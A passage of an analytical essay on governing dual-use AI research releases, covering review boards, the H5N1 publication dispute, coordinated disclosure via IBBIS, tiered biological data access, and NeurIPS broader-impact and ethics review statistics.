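Wasil and colleagues proposed that each company have a "Catastrophic Risk Review Board" to review research before publication, with at least one person from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board could consult outsiders, and each company would choose whether the board's decisions were binding or only advice to the leadership. DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Wasil and colleagues wanted reviews to include specialists in catastrophic risks, which they thought existing reviews could easily overlook.

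Employees understand the company's systems and can see confidential work, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may fear retaliation for opposing a release that leaders want. Anonymous comments, as used at Stanford, would offer some protection, though anonymity is hard to keep on a board of five. Stanford's professors came from departments as varied as anthropology, medicine and philosophy, and were probably freer to object. Neither board included people whom the research might harm, a gap that *ESR* admits.

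Crootof thinks different harms may need different bodies. Hagendorff would like a state agency to monitor the technology and keep some knowledge classified. Until one exists, Hagendorff would share the responsibility among researchers, institutions, journal editors and independent committees. The risk is that each will assume another has done the checking.

A company could reasonably set up a review board with at least one outside member and the power to delay a release for a fixed period, say three months. The leadership could overrule the board sooner, but only by giving written reasons that the outside member could read. This would make overruling the board awkward without letting a few cautious people block a useful result indefinitely.

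### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Members of an entirely external review body would not fear for their jobs, but the body may lack power. The best-known test of such a body came from biology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The natural virus did not spread between people, but it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections by January 2012. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the virologist Peter Palese, who thought that these figures overstated the death rate because mild cases went uncounted.

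Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors sought a security review, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise. The board had up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only without the information needed to repeat the experiments. The board thought the danger outweighed benefits such as better vaccines and monitoring wild birds for the same mutations. Its chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the details.

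The board reversed its advice within months. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization. The researchers also supplied revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread, and the board concluded that the work was less dangerous than it had seemed. But Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, gave a more practical reason. He said there was no good international way to send the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency "was willing to take it on". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

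*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over the journals. The journals delayed the papers anyway, so an advisory body can have influence when publishers want its help. More authority would not have solved the problem Berns described, because a legal order to remove the details would not have created a way to distribute them. A panel that recommends restricted access should therefore first find somebody to check applicants and send out the material. Wasil and colleagues describe an easier case, in which the discoverers of a new nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their paper and gave it to colleagues so that they could quickly develop an antitoxin. The discoverers probably knew exactly whom to contact, whereas the people monitoring bird flu were scattered around the world.

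The board also became involved very late, after the government had paid for the experiments and the scientists had finished them. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the board reviewed the papers in October. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he had called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", so the idea was already available to anyone looking for a dangerous one. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* adds that publicly funded results had never before been withheld after submission because they might be misused. The scientists therefore had little reason to expect this when they accepted the funding.

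A review at the funding stage could have changed the experiments, or at least warned the scientists that they might have to hold back some details. A company would face the same difficulty if its researchers described a result at a conference before its panel had met, so its rules should cover talks and blog posts as well as papers.

The delay was still useful. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year. Wasil and colleagues credit the board's intervention and the pause with giving governments and scientists time to write new safety standards.

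### Delay, avoidance and the burden on small groups

*Nature* published its paper seven months after the board's review in October 2011. Few machine-learning researchers would accept that delay for an ordinary paper, because a rival may publish the same idea within weeks. Quick sorting and deadlines help, but the organisation must also decide what happens if the panel misses a deadline. An ordinary paper could go ahead automatically, but one that the sorters have marked as seriously dangerous should wait for a decision by a named executive, so that nobody can block it indefinitely by doing nothing.

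Hagendorff expects researchers under review to play down risks to get their work published, much as Stanford's early applicants did. Wasil and colleagues warn that a questionnaire completed after a project has ended may simply justify a decision the team has already made. A panel could guard against both problems by asking a colleague outside the project to answer the same questions, then discussing where the two sets of answers differ.

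Small groups may not have enough people for even a well-run review. Stanford's panel for the 35 smaller proposals had 15 members, each of whom read about five proposals. A university can manage that, but a start-up with five employees has nobody to spare and may not know any ethicists. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 14 per cent of respondents had no institutional support on dual use.

In its 2024 submission, Stanford HAI suggested that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than setting up a separate process. A small laboratory could similarly invite one outsider to a meeting it already holds. Wasil and colleagues also mention that an external organisation might eventually run a board for the whole industry. A coalition could run such a board for its smaller members, but they would have to trust it with unpublished work, and probably with the commercial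 secrets in it.

### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, co-wrote another laboratory's policy, which sorts information into secret, private and public and limits what staff are told to what they need for their work. Each of these policies hinders competitors and could also keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

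Other controls apply to people. Google's employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and Wasil and colleagues note that the company has fired some for leaks. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they can say. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry that the findings could reveal trade secrets. This is a legitimate business concern, but such control could also keep the public from learning that a model is dangerous.

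Hagendorff adds that withholding can be a marketing strategy, especially if a company shows its result to chosen journalists while denying it to other researchers. Critics had accused OpenAI of doing much the same with GPT-2.

Crootof responds to the pretext problem by arguing that companies should give their reasons. She adds that public criticism of weak reasons helps the field work out what counts as a good one. But a company with skilled lawyers can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, so outsiders should also look at what it does.

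| What to look at | Suggests a safety reason | Suggests a commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | A particular misuse, and who could commit it | "Safety" in general |
| Material withheld | What a wrongdoer would need | What mainly helps a competitor |
| People given access | Defenders and independent critics | Customers and business partners |
| Related products | The company delays them too | The company sells them at once |
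| Embarrassing results | The company publishes them | The company withholds them too |
| Time limit | A date or condition that the company keeps to | None, or one that keeps moving |

The most reliable signs are that a company delays a product or publishes its own embarrassing results, because it gives up money or reputation by doing so. Naming a particular harm is weaker evidence because it takes almost no effort. None of these signs is conclusive, since a company that sells a product with safeguards may still have good reason to withhold a version without them.

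GPT-2's release looks fairly good by these standards. OpenAI named the misuses it feared, gave outside researchers access and eventually released the full model. GPT-4 is harder to judge. Hiding a model's size does not stop a fraudster who can pay to use it, but it may slow other developers. Wasil and colleagues would count that as a safety benefit, because they fear a closer race would make every company less careful. But a company that cared only about profit would have done the same, so outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's motives from the decision.

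Companies could make the reasons for delays easier to judge by having separate procedures for safety delays and commercial delays, with different people approving each. Managers who can openly delay a paper to protect a product have less need to claim that the paper is dangerous. Each year, companies could tell the coalition how many papers they had delayed for each reason, and for how long, without describing the papers. If a company reported 40 safety delays and no commercial ones, the coalition's outside members would have good reason to ask to see a few of the files.

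## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

A review panel that decides against publishing everything at once has many options besides withholding the work entirely. The Partnership on AI groups these options by timing, audience and content, with conditions on use as an extra control, and expects most researchers to combine several. It expects these measures to delay misuse and make it harder, not to prevent it permanently.

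The choice is easier if the panel knows where a wrongdoer is likely to get stuck. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of voice cloning. Before fraudsters use it regularly, they have to realise that it could help them, get it to work, and find that it brings in more than it costs. Researchers can make the first step less likely by taking care over what they tell journalists, the second by withholding code, and the third by making cloned voices easy to detect. Once a tool is easy to use and profitable, it is very hard to take away, an effect the paper calls the "access ratchet".

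A lack of misuse so far is a weak argument for releasing a technique. In 2019 Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, was three years old. Its developers had not shared their code, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. The lack of misuse up to then was little guide to what would happen if somebody launched a simple app.

### Timing

| Option | Risk it lowers | How it can fail | Cost to honest users |
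|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until safeguards are ready | Misuse before anyone can detect or block it | Nobody finishes the safeguards | A wait of unknown length |
| Staged release, weakest version first | A harmful release that nobody can undo | Watchers miss the misuse, or only the strongest version attracts criminals | Work on a version that will soon be out of date |
| Release after an event, such as a rival's publication | Being the first to spread a dangerous method | The event happens in secret | A wait of unknown length |
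| Release on a date announced in advance | Surprise for defenders | Defenders are not ready, and attackers know when to look | A wait they can plan around |
| Reassessment at set intervals | Publishing before the risks are clear | The panel renews the delay out of habit | Possibly several waits |

When researchers announce a release date, anyone who wants a longer delay has to argue for it. But those who want to publish have to win the argument at every review if researchers only promise to reconsider every two months, an interval Ovadya and Whittlestone mention. A coalition that wants openness to remain the default should prefer fixed release dates and allow an extension only when a particular defence is nearly finished.

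Staged release depends on people detecting misuse of the weaker versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one download in 10,000 leads to misuse and that monitors detect one case in ten. Then 20,000 downloads would lead to about two cases of misuse, with an 82 per cent chance that monitors detect none. A few months with little sign of misuse, like those OpenAI observed before releasing the full GPT-2, are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

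Researchers can also lose credit when they delay publication. Publishing a hash proves that they had a result by a certain date, but not that the result was good. The Partnership on AI suggests having the paper peer reviewed first. Researchers would tell reviewers that they might want a delay and ask for their opinion. If the conference accepted the paper, they would ask it to hold publication until a specific date, and withdraw the paper if it refused. They would also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show employers, which would help young researchers who have to apply for jobs before their papers appear. However, the reviewers would learn the result before it was published.

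### Audience

Researchers can also release work only to selected people. They can judge each request as it comes, or an auditor can give a person or organisation a single clearance for all material up to a given level of risk. Research groups can form trusted communities that share a store of material.

Judging each request separately suits a laboratory that rarely withholds anything, but the checking is often amateurish. Ovadya and Whittlestone complained in 2019 that researchers were vetting applicants with error-prone Google searches. Clearing people once for many releases avoids repeated checks, which is what OpenAI wanted after its slow negotiations over GPT-2, but one mistaken approval then gives access to everything the clearance covers. Sharing within a trusted community needs the least paperwork but is the most unfair to newcomers who don't know anybody in the field.

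Even a good check on applicants turns away many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply, five of them malicious, and the check catches four of the five while wrongly refusing 5 per cent of the others. About 50 honest applicants lose access to keep out four malicious ones. The fifth malicious applicant gets in and, if he can download the files, can pass them to the other four. That risk is a strong reason to offer access through an interface, where the owner can limit queries and close accounts. Refused applicants also need a quick way to appeal.

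Owners can attach conditions through a licence or contract. The Partnership's examples are promises not to pass the material on, to keep it off public sites, to use it only for stated purposes, and to consult the original team before releasing anything. Such promises can alert honest users who may not realise that the material is sensitive, though criminals will ignore them.

Large AI companies now offer this kind of access commercially. Ostrovsky (2026), in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI reserved GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, for "qualified customers", at least initially. The general public could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber either. A company that picks its own audience may favour customers who pay well over researchers who might criticise it. A coalition could therefore ask its members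 to set aside some access for independent critics.

### Content

What to withhold depends on who might misuse it, because code and trained models are useful to less capable groups than a paper is. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that a finished program helps people with almost no skill, and that just drawing attention to an idea can help people who had never thought of it.

The student with the cheap face-swapping method could publish her explanation and results but let others use the method only through a website. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases instead of accepting any recording, which made it harder to copy someone's voice without consent. The student could require the person whose face a user wants to copy to read a sentence on camera. This would stop most blackmailers, but it would also rule out honest work on old films whose actors are dead. She could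 also watermark every video. If she released the code, though, anyone able to edit it could remove both protections.

Other scientists need enough material to check a researcher's claims. The Partnership suggests releasing a small dataset for testing the results, or an encrypted one that lets outsiders verify certain properties of a model. Some researchers have deliberately published code that is hard for non-experts to use. This is a poor compromise because it annoys honest beginners, and one helpful expert can write an easier version for everybody.

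Withholding part of a paper does not work if the missing part turns up elsewhere. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "composition problem", in which two pieces of research can each seem harmless but be dangerous together. A panel that reads one paper at a time is unlikely to notice the danger. Sometimes the goal of the research is itself the problem, so removing details does not help. A program that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them, so researchers who worry about manipulation have to control who uses the program and how.

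### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a well-tested way to combine timing and audience. When somebody finds a flaw in a piece of software, the usual steps are these:

1. The finder privately tells the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the maker doesn't reply, or the flaw affects several makers, the finder can go to a coordinating body such as a computer emergency response team.
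2. The maker confirms the flaw and works out how serious it is.
3. They agree on a date for publication, commonly 90 days after the report.
4. The maker writes a patch and often asks the finder to test it.
5. The maker distributes the patch with a public notice that credits the finder.
6. The finder publishes the details, sometimes after giving users time to install the patch.

If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

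This can work for AI when a few organisations control the defence. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software failed to recognise them. They told two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then assembled a response group like those in computer security. Horvitz (2025) writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the researchers worked confidentially with partners for 10 months. Around July 2024, they told an industry consortium about the weakness and the patches for it. The consortium now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. A public preprint followed in December. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein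 design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection.

With voice cloning, the steps fail at the start, because there are many organizations to tell and none of them can fix the problem alone. Phone companies could make it harder to fake a caller's number, banks could stop identifying customers by voice, and online platforms could look for cloned speech. A 90-day deadline would put little pressure on any of them, since each could reasonably say the problem was someone else's responsibility.

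Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the risk of a leak is about 5 per cent with five organisations and 33 per cent with 40. However, Ovadya and Whittlestone think that some public concern, which secrecy could prevent, may be necessary before companies will spend money on defences.

A coalition can reduce this problem by separating the warning from the method. A bank only needs to know that it should stop trusting voices, while a team building a detector needs samples and perhaps the model. The coalition could give the warning to many organisations and the technical details to a few. Collecting the contacts beforehand would help, because a laboratory that starts looking for the right person at each bank after making a discovery will waste much of the delay.

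### How IBBIS holds the sensitive parts of a paper

The DNA researchers still had to decide what to publish. Bruce Wittmann recalled in an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first patch within a week or two, but that the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to put in the paper and how to release it. Some experts they consulted wanted everything public so that others could build on the work, while others urged restraint. When the team submitted a version that left out details, reviewers at *Science* asked for some of them.

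The solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that checks applicants and decides who may have it. The team asked what each item would add to what a wrongdoer could already do, and made public anything that added little. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the paper's authors, described three tiers for the rest:

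- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code

Each tier would save a wrongdoer more work than the one before.

Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement tailored to the material, which includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason to use the data should find the requirements easy to meet, and that somebody without an institution could explain why. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons and invites them to respond if they disagree. This is much better than refusing without explanation, though the response apparently goes to the organisation that made the decision.

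According to Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the paper, the team gave IBBIS an endowment to store the material and run the programme permanently. The arrangement also allows for declassifying material when the risk falls, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Few researchers could fund something similar for one paper. If checking applicants and storing files cost $50,000 a year, an endowment that could safely pay out 4 per cent annually would need to hold $1.25 million. Sharing one custodian would be cheaper for many laboratories, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to others with sensitive data.

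IBBIS does the job that nobody would take on for the bird-flu papers in 2012. The arrangement also led to more openness. Alexanian noted that the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the 2024 preprint left out. This supports Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 argument that laboratories that already withhold work on their own might release more of it if they had better procedures.

It is harder to judge how well the checks work, because Horvitz's article and the podcast both date from the launch, when Alexanian called the process a pilot, and neither gives figures for requests, refusals or waiting times. IBBIS could publish these figures every year without revealing anything dangerous. A very low refusal rate might mean that the form deters bad applicants or that the committee approves nearly everyone, so outsiders would also need to see the reasons for refusals. A scientist who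 finds a mistake in the restricted data may also be unable to publish the proof without breaking the confidentiality agreement.

### Grading biological data by risk

Deciding paper by paper what to restrict is slow. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose general rules for data that could help an AI model design dangerous viruses. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with each level adding to the controls of the one before.

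| Level | Type of data, in outline | Who gets it | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Everyone | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Registered users | Logs of use, limits on bulk downloading |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People with verified identities | Hardware keys, watermarks |
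| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | People with approval for a particular use | Work inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | People who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already study patients' records through such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England. This is safer than giving files to people who promise not to share them, but secure computers powerful enough to train large AI models are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay to build them so that small laboratories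 can take part.

Proposals to restrict training data assume that a model's abilities depend closely on the data it was trained on, and there is some evidence for this. When developers left certain viral data out of the training sets for two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But Evo 2 improved when researchers later trained it on viral sequences. Leaving data out therefore offers limited protection if anyone can get the same data and train the model on it.

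The proposal covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), adds that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. Trying to remove data already online would probably fail, and could harm public-health systems that rely on it. She thinks it is still unclear how broad the controls need to be. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. If sequences are enough for such predictions, restricting mainly the more detailed laboratory data would leave much of the risk in place.

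Their plan for running the system takes account of scientists' complaints about earlier systems. Committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer, and their refusals are hard or impossible to appeal. Under the plan, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules, and scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to researchers with government grants. During a serious outbreak, regulators would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because rapid sharing could save many lives.

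A system that restricts access to data can also make the data easier to find. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, argues that the country's biological data is scattered among incompatible collections. It wants the federal government to build a system that would bring data together for honest researchers and protect the sensitive parts. Scientists who would resent new restrictions might accept them more readily if they also got better data.

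In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) apply a similar idea to the tools themselves. Their framework has four risk levels, and the checks on users depend on both the risk level and the form of access (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). A developer that lets people query a model through an interface can reach more users at less risk than one that gives them the model, because it can keep its safeguards in place and monitor use.

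The same commentary, by an academic who sits on promotion committees, raises a practical objection. It took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and most still wouldn't value a restricted release as highly. Running a service for approved users also costs money long after the research grant ends. A university that wants its biologists to restrict risky models would have to change its promotion criteria and pay for hosting. Otherwise, researchers who restrict their models would do more work for less credit.

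### The Partnership's guidance on deploying models

In 2023 the Partnership on AI turned to product launches, which its 2021 recommendations had not covered. On 24 October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, it announced draft guidance in London, developed with civil-society groups, academics and companies, including Meta and Microsoft (Partnership on AI, 2023). The Partnership's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covers foundation models, large models trained on broad data that can serve as the basis for many applications. The precautions it recommends vary with the type of model and how a company releases it. The Partnership took comments until 15 January 2024 and promised a revision.

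By November 2024, Partnership on AI had separate checklists for three situations. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) covers the open release of general-purpose models and of advanced models with a narrow purpose. It emphasises cooperation among everyone who supplies, adapts or uses the model, which makes sense because the original developer cannot withdraw a model that others have downloaded. A second checklist, for "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models that people reach through an interface or hosted service, calls for extensive safety measures. The third is for frontier models that a company builds into its own products without releasing them.

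Separate checklists are easier to use than one long list, since a company that only offers an interface does not need advice about downloadable files. But none of the three checklists covers a frontier model that anyone can download, which is the hardest case. A developer that wants to release such a model has a reason to describe it as general-purpose instead of frontier and use the checklist for open release.

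A model can also stop counting as frontier while it is still dangerous. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a model with the abilities of today's frontier system will soon be available to download. A fraudster could do as much harm with it then as with the frontier system now. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this problem by grading data according to what it could help a model do. The Partnership could similarly base its strictest precautions on particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software or imitating a real person, and keep them in force until defenders have caught up.

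## Getting conferences and journals to apply the norms

Most of these release options depend on a laboratory wanting to use them. Conferences and journals can also influence researchers who would not otherwise adopt them, because a paper at a leading venue helps its authors win jobs, tenure, grants and citations. The Partnership on AI therefore considers formal publication a key point at which to influence research norms. Venues also have a reason to act because publishing work that most people consider harmful damages their reputation.

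But a venue that rejects a paper can't stop people from reading it elsewhere. The main-track handbook from NeurIPS (2026) lets authors post preprints under their own names, so a method may have been online for weeks before an ethics reviewer opens the paper. Rejection then denies the authors a publication credit, but a fraudster can still use the method. A company can also skip the venue and announce its work on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

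OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, shows both conferences' influence and its limits. OpenAI put the paper online in May 2020 and also submitted it to NeurIPS, which had just begun to require broader impact statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that the GPT-3 statement ran to 4,337 words, the longest of the year. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won one of the conference's best-paper awards. OpenAI did far more than the rule required, but any technical detail that reviewers might have wanted to hold back would already have been public for months.

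### The broader impact statement of 2020

NeurIPS asked every author to add a section on the ethical aspects and future consequences of the work, both good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers checked whether the section was adequate and could flag a paper for ethical concerns. The programme chairs, who run paper selection, sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of 22 specialists in ethics and policy.

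Thirteen papers got that far. Prunkl and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic datasets. That is strict treatment for papers that reviewers had otherwise liked, but 13 is a tiny share of 9,467 submissions. (The figure of over 11,000 that Prunkl and colleagues give probably includes abstracts whose authors never sent a full paper.)

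Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that NeurIPS gave authors mixed messages. It promised on one page not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Both could be true if reviewers judged the statement and the harm separately, as the Partnership later recommended. In 2020, however, authors could reasonably suspect that an honest statement might get their paper rejected.

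### What authors wrote, and whether it changed their research

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous online survey with 50 respondents, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. Of those 37, 31 wrote their broader impact statement without help from anyone but their co-authors, and a vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statement, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent compared writing the statement to writing fiction.

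The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common that attitude was. Authors who had sought outside help seemed to have fewer rejections, but that comparison rests on about six people. The most useful result is that 92 per cent of respondents said examples of statements would have helped them most. A coalition could write a dozen good examples in a few weeks.

Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors effectively declined to provide one for about 10 per cent of the papers, ranging from 25 per cent in theory to 1 per cent in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of theory papers therefore included a statement even though the rules exempted them. But half of all statements were no longer than 138 words, and authors emphasised the positive, using synonyms of "strength" about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation".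 Ashurst and colleagues concede that such counts are crude, because an author can claim a benefit to hospitals without using any obviously positive word.

Misuse got little attention. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6 per cent of the statements used it, though some authors will have described the same worry in other words. "Surveillance" appeared 79 times. Statements in the 96 papers on computer vision, the field that produces face recognition and forged video, averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in papers on language, even excluding GPT-3's statement.

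Word counts don't show whether authors named specific harms, but Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements. Some teams were specific: one wrote that its scheduling algorithm might put community health workers out of work, and another that its image generator could help people make harmful deepfakes. Others wrote only that a malicious person could misuse the technology, or added a sentence about military use to the end of a list of benefits. Efficiency was the most common theme, at 30 per cent, ahead of bias at 24 per cent and privacy at 19 per cent. Only 6 per cent discussed effects on the media, such as misinformation.

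Almost two-thirds of the statements mentioned who might be affected, often just by naming a field such as healthcare. Only about 10 per cent mentioned timing, usually only to say whether the effects would be immediate. A policymaker could therefore have learned what harm to expect, to whom and when, from at most one statement in ten.

Prunkl and colleagues had reason to expect this. Their analysis compares the NeurIPS requirement with older schemes rather than counting statements. In one of those schemes, a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their work. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who did better had involved specialists from other disciplines.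 NeurIPS authors were probably no lazier than other scientists, but most spent under two hours on their statements and worked only with their co-authors.

None of these studies shows that writing a statement changed anyone's research. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell, and noted that most authors seemed to have written their statements at the end of the project, when it was too late to change much. They suggested interviewing authors and checking whether the concerns in one year's statements influenced the next year's work. NeurIPS then dropped the requirement, which made that comparison much harder.

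The best recent evidence is about ethics flags rather than statements. In the 2026 study by Nishi and colleagues, 17 per cent of flagged papers that later appeared elsewhere had changed their methods or procedures. A reviewer's specific objection may well do more than a general request to reflect, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### The checklist that replaced it

The 2021 chairs said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. One question asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects, which they could do anywhere in the paper.

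NeurIPS improved its requirement by asking only about negative effects, since some authors had used the 2020 statement to advertise their work. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with results instead, so discussion of harms competed for space with material that might impress reviewers. Scattering the discussion through the paper also made it harder to check. Ethics reviewers found that the page references in the checklist were not enough, and often had to read the whole paper.

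### The ethics review

The statement lasted only one year, but the separate ethics review grew. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked that year. An ordinary reviewer flagged a paper by ticking a box and chose the kind of expertise it needed. An algorithm then assigned two of 105 ethics reviewers, whose comments went to the authors for a reply. The chairs decided the few serious cases. They wanted to educate authors rather than police them, so they sent every flagged paper for ethics review, including those likely to fail on technical grounds.

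Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually met the conditions, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Some flagged papers used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others described attacks on publicly deployed systems without the adequate warning to the responsible organisations that coordinated disclosure requires. Ethics reviewers usually asked for more discussion, but sometimes for new experiments or limits on distributing code and data.

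| Conference | Submissions | Papers flagged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 4 rejections, 7 conditional acceptances |
| NAACL 2021, all tracks | 1,967 | 156 | 7 conditional acceptances, one of which became a rejection |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 10,411 | 419 | No apparent issue in 103 |
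| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 447 | 81 | Confirmed issues in 31, severe in 4 |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | No decisions reported |

The 2022 flag counts come from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported them as 362 and 112. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the four severe cases, but the track's chairs made the final decisions.

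Relatively few of these cases concerned downstream consequences. In 2021, reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications and impact, about as many as they flagged for privacy and security (51) or for research integrity, including plagiarism (47). In 2023, the figure was 76 of 395 flagged papers in the main track, or 19 per cent. The pattern was similar at NAACL, the language-processing conference in the table. Its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) explains that most of the conditions concerned human subjects or how researchers had collected their data. A coalition worried about misuse therefore cannot assume that a venue's ethics review checks for it.

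Ordinary reviewers are also inconsistent about what to flag. In 2021 only eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. In an experiment that year, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance, but a paper flagged by one had only about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other.

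The ethics reviewers did better. When two of them read the same paper, both saw a problem in 39 per cent of cases and neither did in 35 per cent, so they agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The choice of papers for ethics review is therefore weaker than the reviewers' judgement.

Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found that no reviewer had flagged some papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. The doctoral student's paper on a cheap face-swapping method could easily have been among them. Bengio and colleagues recommended running an automatic search early in future reviews, which would also avoid singling out authors who discuss harm frankly.

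In 2023 the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37 to 3.77 per cent, which the chairs took as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. That may be true of the datasets track, where the rate fell from 25 to 11 per cent. In the main track, though, 80 of the 2022 flags named no area of concern, which the 2023 form no longer allowed. Without those 80 flags, the main track's rate would have risen from 2.7 to 3.2 per cent.

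### The rules in 2026

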